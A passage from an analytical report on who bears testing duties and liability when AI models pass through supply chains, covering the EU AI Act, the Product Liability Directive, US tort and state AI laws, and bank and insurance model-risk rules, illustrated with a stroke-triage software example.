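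The duties may also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that companies can be excused from the matching parts of the AI Act. These parts can include Article 25, so the Commission could limit the information-sharing rules for medical devices before they take effect, but only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection.

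The European Parliament and Council also made the provider's role somewhat easier for small firms. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation. Those without partner or linked companies may simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only the very smallest firms could do. They must still reach the same level of protection.

### What the laboratory owes, and when fine-tuning changes its role

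The laboratory has separate duties under Article 53 as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. It must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give this to the authorities on request. It must also prepare information for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, which helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and comply with the Act. Finally, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

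Annex XII sets out the minimum information for companies that build on the model. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the kinds of input it takes, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include evaluation results, so a vendor could receive everything on it and still not know how the model performs on brain scans, unless the laboratory had tested that and counted the result among the model's limitations. Laboratories that release a model openly need not prepare this information unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

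These duties are already in force. According to EUbusiness, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the next year, then, the laboratory is the only company in the stroke example with binding duties under this part of the law, and those duties barely address any particular medical use.

The vendor could become a model provider itself by fine-tuning the laboratory's model. According to CERRE's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes one when its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

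Few vendors will come close to the one-third threshold. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data it processes. Suppose the laboratory trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input, and the vendor fine-tunes the same model on 100,000 scans of 10,000 tokens each, or one billion tokens. To reach the threshold, the vendor would have to process 5 trillion tokens, which is 5,000 times as many.

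A vendor often can't find out how much computing power the laboratory used. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A vendor that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own modification, such as the data it had added.

The threshold does not affect who is the provider of the finished system. The vendor can fine-tune so lightly that it has no duties as a model provider, and still have every duty in Article 16 because it sells the stroke product under its own name. Computing power is also a poor guide to medical risk, since a small amount of badly labelled data could make the model miss strokes. If the finished system is high-risk, its provider has to test for such errors however little computing the fine-tuning took.

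### Four versions of the stroke product

The same model can leave different companies with the testing duties, depending on how it reaches the hospital.

| How the product reaches patients | Provider | Deployer | Main duty of the other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device company sells it under its own name | Device company | Hospital | The vendor agrees in writing to supply information and access |
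| The vendor sells it under its own name | Vendor | Hospital | The device company, if it resells the product, checks the markings and paperwork |
| The device company retrains the vendor's certified product in a way nobody planned for | Device company, for the retrained version | Hospital | The vendor supplies documentation, failure modes and access for testing |
| The hospital turns a general chatbot into a stroke-triage tool | Hospital | Hospital | The chatbot's supplier helps, unless it ruled out high-risk use |

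When the device company sells the product as its own, it is the provider under the basic definition, because it had the system developed and marketed it under its own name. It would also be the provider under the rebranding rule if the vendor had already been selling the software, and under Article 25(3) if the software came inside a scanner. As the provider, the device company must show that the training data was suitable, although only the vendor has seen that data.

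The written agreement therefore matters to the device company, which needs evidence of the vendor's tests. Article 25(4) entitles the company to an agreement giving it whatever access to that evidence it needs to comply. Of the four arrangements, this one comes closest to what the theory recommends, because the company with the assets has both the duty to comply and a legal basis for checking the vendor's work.

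If the product keeps the vendor's name, the provider's duties move to the vendor, the poorer of the two companies. The device company becomes a distributor if it resells the software, and mainly has to check that the product carries the right marking, declaration and instructions. The two companies could still sell the same software to the same hospitals, but the device company would no longer have to validate it. The Act doesn't prevent companies from choosing this arrangement for that reason, though a hospital could refuse to buy on those terms.

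Retraining is the least certain of the four. Suppose the device company retrains the vendor's certified product on scans from a new type of scanner. If the vendor had described this retraining in the original assessment and set limits on how much performance could change, the retraining would probably not count as a substantial modification, and the vendor would remain the provider. Without such a plan, a change that affected accuracy would make the device company the provider of the retrained version. The vendor would stay responsible for the unmodified copies it had sold to others. A hospital that retrained the product itself would be in the same position as the device company.

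If the device company had been the provider from the start, its own unplanned retraining would require a new assessment but wouldn't change anyone's role. It is less clear who the provider would be if the vendor made an unplanned change to the device company's product. Article 25 refers to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification, so read literally it could make the vendor the provider. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

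The chatbot case is the most demanding for the hospital. Suppose its IT department connects a general chatbot to the emergency department's records and writes instructions for ranking suspected strokes. The hospital becomes the provider because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't altered the model and isn't selling anything. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a licensed chat system to rank job applicants. The hospital then needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a model it knows almost nothing about. If the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk use, the hospital has no right under Article 25(2) to help from the supplier.

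The boundary is unclear when staff use the chatbot informally. A doctor who asks it to summarise a patient's notes probably hasn't changed its purpose, but one who regularly asks it which of five patients to scan first may have. CERRE discusses similar cases, such as HR staff using an AI office assistant to compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. It also notes that the rule suits AI agents poorly, because they might start a high-risk task without anyone having decided to use them for it.

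### Directly from each supplier, or link by link

It is still unclear whom the laboratory must deal with when the device company is the provider. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Read literally, it requires a written agreement between the laboratory and the device company, even though the laboratory's only customer in this chain is the vendor. Schnurr accepts that the wording favours such direct agreements over the link-by-link sharing he proposes. He relies instead on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, that refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". He thinks this suggests that the duty covers what the provider itself builds in.

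His practical argument, that providers can't sign agreements with companies they have never heard of, is stronger. Some suppliers also don't know that they are part of a high-risk system. For example, an AI agent may call on an outside search service for the first time while running, and the company behind that service would have no reason to expect a contract about medical safety.

Schnurr would limit the legal duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system. They would have to meet only requests tied to a specific obligation under the Act, and a provider could ask for more where the supplier's part had more influence on the risk. He suggests that a supplier could publish general facts about its product, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted outside body. He concedes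 that the Act gives no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the provider.

This proposal would disadvantage the device company in the stroke example. The vendor would owe it information under Article 25(4), but the laboratory would not, because the laboratory has no contract with the device company. The vendor would have to obtain the laboratory's test results through its own contract with the laboratory, and it has little bargaining power. The device company could still use the general information that the laboratory must prepare under Article 53, but if something went wrong, it might have no right to the laboratory's logs. Schnurr observes that the Act's rules on investigating serious incidents don't require suppliers to cooperate, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4).

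Both papers used here come from CERRE, a Brussels think tank with corporate members. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input, though the papers state that the research was independent and that these companies bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, so it would gain from a narrow reading of what suppliers owe. That is a reason to check the argument against the legal text, which gives it less support on disclaimers.

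Schnurr proposes letting suppliers opt out of Article 25(4). The obvious objection is that every supplier would do so in its terms of service. Under his proposal, a supplier that knowingly accepted a high-risk use could not opt out, but this exception applies only where the supplier has a contract concerning the high-risk system. A laboratory that advertised its model to hospitals while forbidding medical use in the small print would remain bound by Article 25(4) if it dealt with the provider directly.

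That safeguard may be weak in practice. The evidence of what a laboratory knew would mostly be in its own sales records, which the device company can't see. Where the laboratory sells only to the vendor, it has no contract with the provider and so wouldn't need a disclaimer.

The Act's wording also counts against his argument. Article 25(2) contains an exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use, but Article 25(4) does not. When the European Parliament and Council rewrote both provisions in July 2026, a month after his paper appeared, they kept the exception in the first and didn't add one to the second, though they named AI models among the supplies it covers. A court could reasonably infer that the difference was deliberate. That makes it risky for a laboratory to rely on a disclaimer when it knows that a customer is building a high-risk product, though it doesn't solve the problem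 of suppliers that nobody can identify.

CERRE leaves open whether a laboratory that has validly ruled out high-risk changes under Article 25(2) still owes cooperation under Article 25(4) if another company uses its system as a component. A broad right to disclaim would bring the law closer to the weak rules for vendors that backfired in the model by Laufer and colleagues, though Tsoy's model gives less reason for concern.

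The Commission could settle much of this in the guidelines that the Act requires it to issue on Article 25 and on substantial modification. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the AI Office planned to treat system classification separately from supply chain obligations. The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, has separate entries for responsibilities along the value chain and for substantial modification. In June 2026 CERRE described both sets of guidelines as still to come, and the Commission does not appear to have published either by early December.

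Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes a draft, open for comment until 23 July, that would put more AI in regulated products into the high-risk category than companies may have assumed. More manufacturers could therefore find that they are providers, and need written agreements with their suppliers, before the Commission has explained what the agreements should contain.

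## Liability law in Europe and the United States

The AI Act sets out who must test a high-risk system, but it doesn't give an injured patient a claim for damages. In Europe that claim will increasingly rest on the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A directive from 1985 still governs products sold earlier, such as a copy of the stroke-triage software sold in November 2026. A later update or substantial modification may bring such a product under the new directive, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

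### Liability without fault

Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software, including AI, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is whoever makes the product, has it made, or puts their own name on it, which is much like the AI Act's definition of a provider.

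A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, any ability it has to keep learning after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside it. The last factor could help in the earlier example of the surgery-risk score and the ward alarm, where neither vendor needed a new assessment under the AI Act. A court could still find the alarm defective if its maker should have expected the scores to change.

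A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence doesn't cover software the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can supply updates for. If the stroke model becomes less accurate as hospitals replace their scanners, the device company may be liable for not updating it. This gives the company a financial reason to monitor the model, which the AI Act doesn't yet provide because the relevant duties have been postponed.

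Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so the device company probably couldn't rely on its own ignorance if the laboratory had published the weakness. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor who advised the German parliament, writes in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) that he knows of no case in forty years in which a manufacturer successfully used the German version of this defence.

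### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. For a stroke patient, the link may be the hardest to prove, because the stroke would have done some damage even if the radiologist had opened the scan at once.

The directive makes this easier in two ways. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

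- They presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was told to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- They presume either or both if proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that the presumed fact is likely.

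The last presumption seems made for AI, though the directive doesn't define "excessive difficulties". Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice.

Wagner points out that a claimant can demand disclosure of evidence only from the defendant, and only once the lawsuit has begun. A patient who sues only the device company therefore can't use this right to get the vendor's training records. This gives the patient a reason to sue the vendor and the laboratory too, even if neither is likely to pay much.

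### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. They can also recover the financial losses that result from such harm, such as a stroke patient's lost wages. A borrower wrongly turned down by a bank's model, or a rejected job applicant, has ordinarily suffered none of these harms and so has no claim for the lost loan or job. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents: companies that sell them under their own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agents lose.

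Wagner identifies a less obvious gap in the directive, which excludes information from the definition of a product in one of its recitals. This is in line with a 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about a newspaper that printed harmful health advice. He concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice creates no liability under these rules, even if someone is injured. The directive probably still covers the stroke product, because its software performs a function, reordering a list. If the vendor sold the same model as an assistant that described scans to doctors in words, the device company would have a better argument that the fault lay in information. Courts have not yet decided how to distinguish software from information.

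The European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to Wagner, the proposal would have added rights to evidence and presumptions of causation to national laws on fault-based liability. It would have helped a rejected borrower prove a case, but the borrower would still have needed a national law that recognised the loss.

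The withdrawal remains controversial. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposal. The AI Act is a weak substitute for compensation, though, because its fines don't go to the people harmed.

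### Suing the device company, the vendor or the laboratory

When the stroke product carries the device company's name, the patient can sue that company as the manufacturer. The directive makes the company liable for components it built in or allowed someone else to connect. The patient can also sue the vendor if its model was defective and made the whole product defective, and can sue the laboratory on the same basis. If the laboratory is outside the EU, the importer of its model and the laboratory's authorised representative may also be liable. Wagner warns that such representatives often act for many foreign manufacturers and may not have the money to pay, and suggests compulsory insurance.

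The laboratory has the best chance of avoiding liability. A general-purpose model that was never meant to read scans may not be defective just because it reads them badly. Component makers also have a defence if they prove that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions its manufacturer gave them. The hospital isn't a manufacturer here, but the patient could sue it under national rules on medical negligence.

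All companies liable under the directive are jointly and severally liable, and no contract between them can reduce the patient's claim. A company that has paid can recover some or all of the money from the others under national law.

Patients are in a much worse position if the product carries the vendor's name and the device company only resells it. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The device company would avoid liability by naming the vendor. If the laboratory's model wasn't defective, the patients would then have a €20 million claim against a company with €3 million. Choosing whose name goes on the product can therefore move both the AI Act's testing duties and the cost of failure to the poorer company. Denmark's draft law would narrow this gap by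 making a distributor pay unless it could show that it wasn't at fault, according to a survey of national laws by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

### The waiver for small software makers

Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds software into its product can't recover from the maker of a defective software component if the two companies agreed by contract to waive the manufacturer's right of recourse and the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Without such an agreement, the manufacturer keeps that right, however small the vendor is.

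Under the EU definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The stroke vendor qualifies with 40 staff, €3 million in assets and €4 million in turnover. It would keep the protection for that component if it later grew, although a new version might count as a new component.

A vendor's owners also affect whether it counts as small. If the device company employed 3,000 people and bought 30% of the vendor, the vendor would have to add 30% of those employees, or 900, to its own headcount and would no longer count as small. Venture capital funds can generally hold up to half of a startup without adding to its headcount.

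The table shows who finally pays for the €20 million failure, assuming the patients collect the full amount from the device company. In the second case, the court attributes 50% of the harm to the vendor, 30% to the laboratory and 20% to the device company.

| Cause of the failure | Waiver | Device company | Vendor | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model alone | No | €17 million | €3 million | €0 |
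| Vendor's model alone | Yes | €20 million | €0 | €0 |
| All three companies | No | €6.8 million | €3 million | €10.2 million |
| All three companies | Yes | €14 million | €0 | €6 million |

The second case follows the German approach. The German federal government's bill to adopt the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), divides the final cost mainly according to who caused the harm. It also keeps a general rule of German civil law under which the remaining companies share whatever one of them can't pay. The vendor owes €10 million and has €3 million, so the other two divide the missing €7 million in proportion to their own shares.

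The device company probably couldn't ask the laboratory to help cover a claim it had chosen to waive. In that case, the waiver would cost the device company €7.2 million, even though the vendor could never have paid more than €3 million.

If the base model alone caused the failure, the laboratory would owe the device company the full €20 million, and a waiver agreed with the vendor would not reduce that amount. Any liability cap in the laboratory's contract with the vendor probably wouldn't bind the device company, which never signed that contract. The device company would benefit here from having no contract with the laboratory, although this made it harder to get information under the AI Act.

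The vendor's protection is also incomplete. Article 12(2) stops the device company from seeking recourse against the vendor, but patients can still sue the vendor directly, and a laboratory that had compensated them could sue for the vendor's share. A vendor that wanted complete protection would need the device company to promise to cover those claims too.

### Does the waiver reduce care?

The waiver relieves a company of the cost of its own mistakes, which is the obvious objection to it. This makes little difference for the stroke vendor, which already has too little to lose to justify spending €150,000 on the test.

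But the waiver gives the device company more reason to act. The test is worth €170,000 to the company when it can recover the vendor's €3 million, and €200,000 when it can't. If the company can inspect the vendor's work or run the test itself, the waiver might even improve safety slightly. If it has no access to the model, it will want the test more but still can't verify it.

The answer changes if the vendor has money. Under the EU definition, a small enterprise can have more than €10 million on its balance sheet if its turnover stays below that, so an AI startup with 45 staff, €4 million in revenue and €60 million from investors still counts as small. It could pay the whole €20 million. With recourse, the test would save it €200,000 a year in expected payments, so it would have good reason to spend the €150,000 on testing. A waiver of recourse would remove that reason, although the startup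 doesn't need protection from bankruptcy.

The device company doesn't have to agree, and a sensible one would give up such a claim only in return for a lower price or proper access to the vendor's tests. The risk is greatest where the vendor has a model that the device company can't get elsewhere. A vendor's size is a poor measure of whether it can afford to be careful, so it would have been better to tie the waiver to the vendor's ability to pay, or to evidence that it had tested the product. As it stands, the rule mostly moves money from device companies to poorly funded vendors, and is likely to reduce care mainly among well-funded ones.

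It is unclear how much Article 12(2) adds. Covington reports that neither the German nor the Slovak draft includes it. The German government considers it only a clarification, because companies can already waive claims against each other as long as the injured person loses nothing. On that view, a large vendor or the laboratory could negotiate a waiver too.

Wagner accepts the principle but warns that German courts could void the waiver. Vendors will usually put it in their standard terms, and the courts can strike out standard terms that depart unfairly from the ordinary legal rule, which here is recourse. He recommends that the law expressly allow such waivers for small software makers. Otherwise, a startup could find out only after a failure that its waiver was void.

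### Adoption by the member states

The directive binds companies only through national law, and many countries are late in adopting it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting it, twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

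The German Bundestag later scheduled a vote on modernising product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

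If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a patient there can't sue a private company directly under the directive. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may have trouble reading its rules on software, disclosure and new presumptions into a statute written for physical goods. The patient might instead have a claim against the state for the delay.

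EU member states aren't supposed to make the rules stricter or weaker except where the directive allows it, but their laws are starting to differ. Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive permits. Covington also reports that a Danish court could order a defendant to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland would let its courts specify only how existing evidence is presented. In the stroke patient's case, this difference could decide whether the device company has to turn thousands of raw alerts into a table of missed strokes.

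### Negligence and component parts in the United States

In the United States, most of the equivalent rules come from state law. A patient who sues for negligence must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness. For a faulty design, however, many states require evidence that a safer design was feasible, which is hard to provide for a trained model. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

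The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, sets out the component-parts doctrine. A component's supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound but building it into the product made the product defective, the supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in the integration.

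If the laboratory's general model worked as described but the vendor's fine-tuning made it miss small bleeds, the laboratory would have a strong defence, but the vendor would not because its stroke model would itself be defective. If the vendor's model were sound and the device company had set the alert threshold too high, the vendor might also avoid liability, unless it had helped to design that part of the product.

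This American rule is close to the European defence for component makers, but in Europe the supplier has to prove the defence. The American rule could also discourage cooperation. Technical advice about a component doesn't by itself count as substantial participation, but a laboratory whose engineers helped to design the triage product would risk liability. A cautious laboratory might therefore avoid the medical testing it is well placed to help with.

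American patients also carry more of the risk that a vendor can't pay. Many states have limited joint and several liability, some by making each company responsible only for its own share. In a state that applies this rule without exceptions, patients in the earlier three-company example would receive €4 million from the device company, €6 million from the laboratory and €3 million from the vendor. They would lose the remaining €7 million, which the other two companies would have to pay in Europe. However, American litigants can generally demand documents from companies that aren't defendants, so patients may find it easier to get the vendor's records.

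### California, Colorado and federal law

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule covers the laboratory that develops a model, the vendor that modifies it and the hospital that uses it.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI itself, but it doesn't make the device company, the vendor, or the laboratory liable. Each can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company, as when the device company blames the vendor and the vendor blames the laboratory.

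Colorado went further in assigning duties, and did so for losses that the European directive leaves out. Its SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. Developers and deployers each had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Developers, including companies that substantially modified another company's system, had to tell deployers about the system's limitations and how they had evaluated it. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, notify the people affected and offer an appeal against adverse decisions. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected borrower couldn't have sued under it.

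Those duties never took effect. The legislature first postponed them from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced them with SB 26-189, a narrower law due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law no longer requires developers or deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination, which it leaves to other laws. Developers, such as a bank's AI vendor, must still document their systems for deployers, and deployers must notify people and provide for human review of adverse decisions.

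Federal policymakers have been pushing against such state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticising Colorado's by name. An executive order can't override state liability law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

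For medical devices, an older form of federal pre-emption matters more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that received full premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared by the quicker route, which mainly requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Stroke-triage software has generally reached American hospitals without full premarket approval, so an injured patient could probably still sue.

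## What bank, insurance and health regulators require of firms that buy models

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. Bank, insurance and health regulators can act earlier, because they license, inspect or fund established firms and can ask whether anyone tested the models those firms bought.

Bank, insurance and health regulators all start from the rule that an established firm may outsource work but keeps the legal duty for it. American bank regulators wrote in guidance of June 2023 that using third parties doesn't reduce a bank's responsibilities. State insurance commissioners take the same position on insurers, and the EU has made it binding on financial firms. The rule is convenient for regulators because they have authority over the established firm and often little or none over its suppliers. It also puts the duty on a company that can usually pay for a failure.

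The rule alone doesn't specify what the incumbent must check or give it a way to do so. In the stroke example, making the device company liable for €20 million led to a test only if the company could verify the vendor's work. A useful regime would specify the checks and give the incumbent access to the evidence, but few existing regimes do both.

### Validating a model without its code

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

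SR 26-2 covers vendors in two paragraphs. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and method private, but they still describe validation as an important part of managing the risk. The bank can validate the model itself or hire an outside party to do it. Sound practice in both cases means understanding the model's design, data and performance, and then comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

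Suppose a vendor sells a bank a conventional statistical model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The bank tests the model on the original applications for 10,000 loans it made two years ago. The model predicts 300 defaults, close to the actual 310. But it predicts 40 defaults among the 1,000 self-employed borrowers, where there were 90, and 260 among the other 9,000, where there were 220. The two errors nearly cancel, so the bank finds them only if it checks the groups separately. It could then adjust the scores of self-employed applicants (an "overlay", in the guidance), stop using the model for them, or ask the vendor to rebuild it.

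The bank can do all this without seeing any code. It can also compare the model with its own older scorecard, or change one input at a time and see whether the score moves sensibly. But the bank has no repayment records for applicants it turned down, so it can't easily tell how many of them the model would have judged wrongly. And only the vendor can rule out that the model was trained on some of the loans the bank tests it on, perhaps obtained through a credit bureau. If it was, a good result on those loans proves little.

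Under the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to require evidence of how the vendor had developed the product and test results showing that it worked. The bank was also supposed to expect the vendor to keep monitoring the model and disclose the results, and to have a plan of its own in case the vendor stopped supporting the model. The vendor section of SR 26-2 includes none of these points. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". A bank can still ask for test results, but it can no longer cite a passage saying that its regulator expects the vendor to provide them.

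The new guidance also has a narrower reach. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also cover a smaller bank with many complex models. The FDIC had generally applied the 2011 guidance to banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The great majority of American banks are below $30 billion, and they are the least likely to employ people who can test a model or to have much influence over a vendor. The agencies reason that a small bank's ordinary risk management suits its size. That is reasonable for a bank with a few simple models, but less so for one that approves most of its loans with a purchased score.

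Even a large bank can ignore SR 26-2 without breaking a rule. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote allows for action where poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. In effect, an examiner who objects to a bank skipping validation would have to show that skipping it was unsafe, which is easier once the loans have gone bad.

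The guidance also defines model risk narrowly, as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", with losses and errors in financial statements among the examples. When a model rejects a creditworthy borrower, the bank loses only the profit on one loan. A bank could therefore follow SR 26-2 carefully and still pay little attention to such errors, although fair-lending law protects the borrower in some cases.

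### Generative AI is outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Many products that startups build on a large laboratory's model therefore fall outside the only federal bank guidance written specifically about validating models.

The guidance can cover only part of a product. Suppose a language model sorts the payments in an applicant's bank statements into categories, and a conventional model uses those categories to calculate a credit score. The guidance covers only the scoring model. A careful bank would still have to examine the categories, because the guidance includes the quality of a model's inputs in the model's risk, but the bank would find no advice there on how to test the language model that produced them.

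Under the footnote that excludes generative AI systems, a bank's own risk management should determine what controls those systems need. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must therefore still deal with the risks. The general law on unsafe practices, lending and consumer protection also still applies. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

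The closest thing to a replacement is a framework that the OCC (2026) wrote for its examiners. It concerns banks' use of "Super Intelligence", which evidently includes fairly ordinary business software, since the listed uses include fraud detection and customer service. The framework's sixteen components include third-party and vendor risk, testing, performance monitoring and "extensions" to model risk management. It also covers agents.

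This gives examiners of national banks a list of subjects to raise. But the OCC presents the controls and risk tiers as examples, and it doesn't supervise the many state-chartered banks that answer to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. As of 9 July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described that request as planned. Opinions also differ on whether new rules are needed. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use tools they already have. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusions.

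The Bank Service Company Act lets American bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, including statistical work, as if the bank were doing the work itself. This power could reach model vendors, but regulators have mostly used it on large technology suppliers, so they probably won't examine a startup with 40 staff.

### DORA gives access but doesn't name the test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Unlike SR 26-2, it is binding law. It covers digital services that firms buy on an ongoing basis, including models that a vendor hosts and a bank uses over the internet.

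Under Article 28, a financial firm that uses such a service remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. Before signing, it must investigate the supplier, assess the risks and decide whether the service supports a "critical or important" function. It must keep a register of its contracts and, for critical or important functions, have a plan for leaving the supplier.

Article 30 lists what the contracts must contain. Every contract has to describe the service, state whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it, and oblige the supplier to help when an incident occurs. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include:

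- precise performance targets;
- notice of developments that could materially affect the service;
- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its regulator;
- a transition period if the firm leaves.

The device company in the stroke example lacked this audit right. A bank whose lending depends on a vendor's model can insist on seeing the vendor's test records, and the vendor can't treat the demand as unusual because the bank isn't allowed to sign a contract without that right. An American bank has to negotiate for the same access.

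DORA is about keeping digital services secure and running. The performance target in a contract could be that the model responds 99.9% of the time, and the model could meet it while misjudging every self-employed applicant. Nothing in Articles 28 and 30 obliges the bank to compare predictions with outcomes. The bank could also set a target for accuracy, but it would have to do so on its own initiative. SR 26-2 describes the comparison but doesn't give the bank a right to the evidence, which DORA does. A bank that followed both would be fairly well placed to check the model. For credit scoring in the EU, the AI Act will eventually require the provider to do some of the missing testing.

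DORA is also weaker further up the supply chain. The laboratory behind the vendor's model would usually be a subcontractor. The EU's financial supervisory authorities drafted detailed rules requiring firms to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors for important services, but in January 2025 the European Commission rejected that requirement because it went beyond what DORA authorised. The final rules still require firms to assess the risks of subcontracting and set conditions for it in their contracts. A bank will probably learn which laboratory its vendor uses but be unable to inspect it.

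Regulators can directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Designation depends on how much the financial system relies on a supplier, so a specialist vendor is very unlikely to qualify.

### Insurance commissioners try to reach vendors

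In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts texts that each state can choose to adopt. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had issued the bulletin by early 2026.

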